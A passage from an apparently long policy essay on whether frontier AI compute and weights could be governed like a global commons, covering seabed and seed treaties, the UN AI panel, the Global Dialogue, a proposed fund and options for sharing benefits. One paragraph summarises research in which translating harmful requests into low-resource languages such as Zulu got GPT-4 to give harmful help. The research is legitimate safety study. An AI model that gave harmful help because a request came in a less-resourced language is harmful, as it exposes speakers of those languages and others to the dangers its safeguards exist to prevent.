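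Chips are in the same position as that seabed. A cluster in Texas is on American territory and belongs to a company. Moving it into orbit would make no difference, because under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers, and their owners keep their property.

| | Deep seabed | Antarctica | Frontier compute and closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Humanity | Disputed; claims frozen | Mostly American and Chinese companies |
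| Who may use it | Holders of a contract with the Authority | Any state, for peaceful purposes | Customers whom owners and governments accept |
| Who decides | The Assembly and the Council | 29 states, by consensus | Owners and the governments over them |
| What a state without the technology gets | A vote, reserved sites and a share of revenue | Scientific results and, if it joins, a place at meetings | What it can buy |

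Chips also exist only because someone paid to design and make them, whereas the nodules would lie on the seabed even if nobody invested in mining. Companies would build fewer clusters if they expected to have to hand them over. The convention's drafters did not have to take the Area from anyone, but to make existing chips common heritage, states would have to take them from their owners. This would require the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which they are very unlikely to give.

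Governments have tried once to apply the principle to resources inside national borders. In 1983 members of the UN's food agency declared plant genetic resources a heritage of mankind, including the newest commercial varieties. The United States and several other countries with large seed companies did not accept this, and by 1991 members had agreed that the principle was subject to national sovereignty. A 2001 treaty then created a common pool of seeds from important crops. Companies that use the pool to develop a new variety must pay part of their sales into a fund if they restrict others from using that variety for research and breeding. Otherwise, payment is voluntary.

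Frontier AI is therefore not a global commons under existing law. States could still agree to create a common pool, as they did for seeds, using compute or models that owners contributed voluntarily or for payment. They could adopt a rule like the one for new plant varieties, under which a developer would pay if it kept its weights closed but not if it published them.

### Training data, worldwide risk and dependence

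The argument closest to common heritage is that humanity supplied the models' raw material, its writing and images. A developer can reply that it supplied the chips and engineering and paid most of the cost, but that reply is incomplete because seabed miners would also pay for nearly everything and still owe a share of their revenue.

The better reply is that the writing already belongs to someone. A novelist in Lagos owns her book and may have a claim to payment, but that claim doesn't pass to Nigeria or to humanity. Sharing revenue among countries in proportion to the data used from each would also favour those with a lot of text online, which are mostly rich. The argument therefore supports paying authors or taxing developers for a common fund, but it doesn't give countries a right to vote on how a developer uses its models.

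Worldwide risk is a stronger reason to give other countries a say, as the all-affected principle implies. But states have usually dealt with dangerous activities on one another's territory without sharing ownership. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, for example, they agreed to notify one another quickly of nuclear accidents but left the power stations under national control. The 1992 climate convention calls climate change a *common concern of humankind*, which means states must cooperate on the problem but keep their own resources.

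Common concern suits frontier AI better than common heritage does. It could support rights to be warned early of dangerous models, to see safety test results and to help set minimum standards. Antarctic inspections are a useful precedent for checking compliance. However, a data centre's secrets are far more valuable than a research station's, so inspectors would need to confirm what a cluster was doing without copying the weights.

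The argument from dependence is that a country whose hospitals and banks run on a foreign model needs protection against suddenly losing access to it. People also depend on imported oil and medicine without concluding that humanity owns the facilities that produce them. However, governments have limited suppliers' rights in such cases. For example, World Trade Organization rules let a country license a local firm to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent, under certain conditions.

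This remedy works for medicines because a patent has to describe the invention. Model weights are secret, so permission to copy them would be useless without the file. Dependence on AI justifies guarantees of continued service better than it justifies permission to copy the weights. These guarantees could include notice before a cut-off, published reasons and a quick appeal to a neutral body.

### Genetic data from the high seas

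Minerals are a poor model for weights because only one company can use a given nodule. Genetic data are a closer model, since a laboratory can copy the sequence of a deep-sea bacterium as easily as a developer can copy weights. The high seas treaty of 2023, formally the Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas beyond National Jurisdiction, covers samples of marine organisms and the digital data derived from them. It entered into force in January 2026, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin expects the first conference of its parties in early 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

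Negotiators disagreed about whether these genetic resources were common heritage or free for anyone to take. The text that the United Nations publishes lists both the common heritage principle and the freedom of marine research among its general principles. It then concentrates on what users must do:

1. A research team gives notice, normally six months before it collects samples, through a public information system.
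2. Once it begins to use the material, it has up to three years to place samples and sequence data in collections and databases open to the public.
3. Developed countries pay into a fund each year, initially an extra 50% of their contribution to the treaty's budget.
4. The parties will decide later whether users should also pay when they sell products, by a three-quarters majority if they cannot reach consensus.

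No international authority owns the data or licenses each use. A company in Boston can develop a drug from a public sequence and keep the factory, the patent and most of the income. Poorer countries receive open data, training and some money.

The treaty is a closer match for weights than the seabed regime because it provides for sharing something that can be copied, without rationing it. But a genetic sequence is more like training data. Weights are more like a drug developed from the sequence, since a developer makes them from shared material at great expense, and the treaty does not require anyone to give away a drug. Applied to AI, the treaty's approach would mean public datasets, including in languages that commercial developers neglect, and payments from the companies that profit from those datasets.

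Genetic sequences, like CERN's measurements, are usually safer to publish than the weights of a model good at hacking. A treaty on AI could require developers to publish models that had passed safety tests and allow them to keep the others closed. Countries without frontier compute would then have a right to some models, but they would need a vote on the tests to stop developers from withholding every valuable model as dangerous.

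## United Nations bodies and the countries without frontier compute

A country with no advanced chips still has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every UN member discuss what to do about it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also wants a Global Fund on AI for developing countries.

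| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue | Proposed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and shorter briefs | An annual meeting of up to two days | Basic AI capacity in developing countries |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, for three years | All UN members, companies, researchers and civil society | Undecided in July 2026 |
| Money | Existing UN resources and donations | Existing UN resources and donations | Target of $3 billion |
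| Powers | Assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy | Discusses; co-chairs write a summary | Would pay for skills, data and computing power |
| Compute or models it controls | None | None | None |

### The scientific panel

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, bars UN staff from serving, and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or affiliation.

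These rules distribute seats far more evenly than compute is distributed. The United States and China have two members each, although together they host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Eight members come from Africa and one from the small Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis. But all members serve as individuals, so the Senegalese member, for example, doesn't speak for Senegal and may not take instructions from its government.

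In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over how closely the panel should be linked to governments. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more influence over nominations, but richer countries refused. Most governments agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones.

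Governments must approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which gives them more control over it than they have over the AI panel. But the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a set of reports, while the AI panel published its first report within four months of its first meeting. The speed is probably worth the loss of control, because an AI assessment that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more. The loss of control mainly hurts governments with few scientists of their own, which have little influence over what the panel studies.

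The Assembly gave the panel no new budget. Its secretariat says contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, made the work possible.

The panel reviews existing research and cannot require a developer to hand over a model or its test results. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observed that even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Assembly also limited both new bodies to non-military AI. In June, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, citing possible use by foreign military intelligence, and the limit makes it hard for either body to assess that reason.

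### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Under the Dialogue's terms, participants can hold discussions and exchange good practice but cannot make binding rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, summarise the results.

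The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement from the first summary: AI could help countries develop, gaps in computing power and skills affect which countries can govern it, human rights need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of these points would require a frontier developer to change its plans, and hardly any government would dispute them.

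The next meeting, on 3–4 May 2027 in New York, could produce something firmer (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Dialogue has a mandate for only this one further meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The Assembly can extend the mandates of both the Dialogue and the panel during the session that opens in September 2027.

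Several companies that control compute or models have joined a smaller forum, the AI for Good Global Commission, which the head of the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch in July. Its roughly 44 members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kazakhstan. Those three countries can now speak directly to the owners of chips and models, but most countries have no seat on the commission. Its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which would not give them a say over how models are governed.

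### Objections from Washington and demands from the South

The Assembly created both bodies by consensus, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

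Neither of the two bodies can regulate anything at present, so the American objection does not fit their current role. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The objection is more reasonable as a worry about the future, because Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he wanted a global system for governing AI. The United States attended that meeting, but at working level, and an adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption and economic growth.

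The Group of 77, the bloc for which Oweke negotiated, usually speaks jointly with China. On their behalf, Uruguay called in February for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, as it has in its own organisation in Shanghai. This suits China, which can offer training and technical help without giving anyone a vote on its companies' models. A poorer member of the bloc might want a say over Chinese models too, but would struggle to get that into a joint statement with China.

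A government's statement may also leave out what matters to its citizens. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the Geneva meeting, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. The statements by the European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights. According to the analysis, the best chance of real commitments is in universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on that access.

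Civil society groups from the South asked for more than access. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, two networks made five demands of the Dialogue:

- an end to "AI extractivism", their term for taking labour, minerals, energy and water from the South to build AI
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate negotiations under which every state has duties but richer ones have more
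- accountability for companies that control data and AI
- rules on data that make the world more equal
- investment in global public compute

Public compute would do most to change who controls the technology, provided the countries using it helped run it. Some groups have also had to press for their own place. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a signed letter sent to the Dialogue's co-chairs in April, is about how organisations other than governments would take part.

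### A $3 billion fund

The UN's 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund in 2024. UN members then asked Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. His July 2025 report discussed how to bring every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

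In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share training and expertise.

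How far would the money go? Suppose the fund raised all $3 billion, spent it only on compute and divided it among the 118 countries that the advisory body counted as outside the leading AI initiatives. Each could rent systems like the one a university would need to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, which costs about $732,000 a year and serves 32 users at once:

- Money per country: $3 billion ÷ 118 ≈ $25.4 million
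- Systems per country for one year: $25.4 million ÷ $732,000 ≈ 35
- Simultaneous users per country: 35 × 32 ≈ 1,100

This would help a country's universities and hospitals, but only for a year. If the countries pooled the money instead, they could buy one leading cluster at the 2025 price of about $3 billion. By 2028 the same sum would buy about a seventh of one, based on cost estimates in the Oxford plan for a joint laboratory. The fund could therefore help many countries use AI better, but not keep them at the frontier.

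A commentary in Tech Policy Press argued that the UN's approach entrenches the concentration of power that its own panel warns about. That criticism would be fair if a fund spent most of its money on American cloud services, but less fair if it bought machines for regional centres and trained people to run them. Either way, the fund would depend on goodwill, whereas a company must offer a reserved site or a share in a joint venture to get a contract to mine the deep seabed.

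### The 118 countries, two years later

The advisory body's 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN. They included the OECD's AI principles, a G7 statement and the declarations from summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

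At the start of July 2026, the scientific panel was still citing a figure from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries were in none of the seven initiatives. Less than a week later, many of the 118 were among the 163 delegations in Geneva. If all the delegations came from the UN's 193 members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 attended. Some of the 118 have also joined one of the two rival groups. Laos, for example, is now a founder of the Chinese-led organisation.

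Far fewer countries are now absent from the discussion, but control over the technology has hardly spread. According to the panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China therefore produced 88% of the total. Fortune (2024) reported that no developing country hosted any of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models, evidently without classing China as a developing country.

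Signing a summit declaration gives a country no rights over anyone's model, so the figure of 118 was a poor measure of power. Britain belonged to all seven initiatives and still lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

### How a lack of access could weaken a country's voice

UNCTAD (2025) concluded that most developing countries have a large stake in AI's future but limited influence over its direction. The scientific panel likewise argues that a country without infrastructure or the means to test models risks losing its chance to shape standards. Both claims are plausible. There is good evidence of gaps in compute, skills and language, but much less evidence of how far each gap reduces a country's influence.

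Expertise is the most obvious link between having compute and being able to govern AI. Officials who have never worked with an advanced model will find it harder to judge a proposed rule for one. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to UNCTAD figures cited by the panel. But most governments in rich countries also lack the technical staff to keep up, so a lack of compute is not the only problem.

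Poor countries also have less research on their own circumstances. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that AI's effects vary with a country's institutions. The comparison is rough, since the American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs. But if American results don't apply to Denmark, they probably don't apply to Ghana either, and a Ghanaian negotiator without local studies has less evidence to use.

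Few governments can test a frontier model before its release. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI, the American testing centre, has agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A government without such an agreement usually has to wait until the model is public. Some tests also examine a model's internal activity, and outsiders need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model. Nine governments and the European Commission founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, with Kenya as the only African member. Those who run the tests are well placed to write the standards, but testing does not guarantee control, since Britain helped to test Fable 5 and later lost access to it.

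Many models also work badly in local languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the panel reports that developers build and test AI for a small fraction of them. It estimates that over 1,000 now have enough data and digital use to be included. The gap affects safety as well as quality. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023). GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. For 79% of the requests, it gave harmful help in at least one of four such languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the panel found in 2026 that models still give unsafe answers more readily in these languages.

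Those experiments measure how models behave, so any claim about the effect on a country's political influence rests on argument. Zulu speakers have a particular interest in stricter tests, which a testing body without Zulu speakers is less likely to ask for. As an example, the panel says safeguards designed elsewhere may miss an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages.

A country without compute, chip factories or a large market also has little to offer in exchange for a concession. Research on the UN Security Council suggests that a vote can make up for this. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it held one of the council's rotating seats, and UN aid by 8%. The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, so powerful states care how its members vote. The Dialogue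 makes no binding decisions, so a seat there is unlikely to be worth nearly as much.

The Dialogue's consultations show that the agenda depends on who takes part. Among the groups that sent more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. Because respondents chose whether to take part, the submissions are weak evidence of world opinion, and they do not measure whose priorities prevailed.

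The link between compute and influence would be hard to measure directly, because rich countries have more of both, as well as more diplomats. Researchers could follow countries that suddenly gained compute, for instance through a donated cluster, and count how often those countries' proposals reached the final text of a standard.

### Sharing money, compute or models

*Benefit sharing* means helping people in other countries gain from AI sooner or more fully than they otherwise would. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, groups the options by what a country receives. Each option gives the country control over something different.

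| What the country receives | Examples | What it can decide | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash transfers, a development fund, shares in AI companies | How to spend the money | Any assurance that someone will sell it chips or models |
| The means to build AI | Computing power, data, skilled staff, training methods | What to build, while the compute lasts | A say over models built elsewhere |
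| Models | Applications, accounts, open weights | How to use a model and, with open weights, how to adapt it | A say over the next model |

Shares are the only item in the table that could carry voting rights, but a poor country would usually hold too few to decide anything.

Dennis and colleagues identify five problems that could affect any of the options. One is that sharing may be redundant, because companies already sell AI in most countries. The panel estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. This objection is much stronger for models than for chips or money, which markets have spread far less widely.

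Sharing may also be unworkable because a developing country may want independence, while a state with frontier developers may want customers, allies or support for its own rules. Some officials in the Trump administration have favoured spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals in emerging markets. That is a reason to offer other countries accounts on American systems, but not to help them build their own models.

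Sharing may also increase risk. Giving a country open weights or a large cluster may give someone there the means to attack others, and rivals might respond by speeding up their own AI development. Sharing money or ordinary digital infrastructure carries much less of this risk. Countries can also limit sharing for strategic reasons, as the United States does with export controls.

The fifth problem is coercion. A state that gives compute can threaten to take it away, and the recipient may have to change an unrelated policy to keep it. The panel similarly observes that wider access to compute would reduce the "coercive power" of withdrawing it.

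Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for health or education, while governments discuss more ambitious ones, possibly at the Global Dialogue. This is sensible for people who need help now. But the safest projects give recipients the least control over AI, so governments could carry them out for years without changing who makes the rules.

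### Access without a vote, and a vote without access

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. One country has a free account for the model but no say in the release. Its banks can use the model to find and fix their security flaws, but the country cannot stop the developer from making the same tool available to criminals. A second country has no account but has one of 20 votes on an international board that must approve the release. It can argue for a delay, but if it loses the vote, its banks face the new attacks without the model's help.

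The first country needs a vote to influence the release, and more chip-hours would not give it that influence. Another vote would not help the second country, which needs access to repair its banks. Either remedy may also be useless without some of the other. Half the members of the International Seabed Authority did not attend its July 2026 assembly, and a government with no experience of frontier models would find it hard to vote well on one even if it attended the meeting.

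Access to compute can also make a country's vote less free. If its hospitals run on donated compute, its government may hesitate to vote against the donor. Guterres called in Geneva for developing countries to have "locked-in" access. To protect their votes as well, an agreement would have to fix the supply for several years, forbid the donor from cutting it over a country's vote, and let a neutral body decide disputes.
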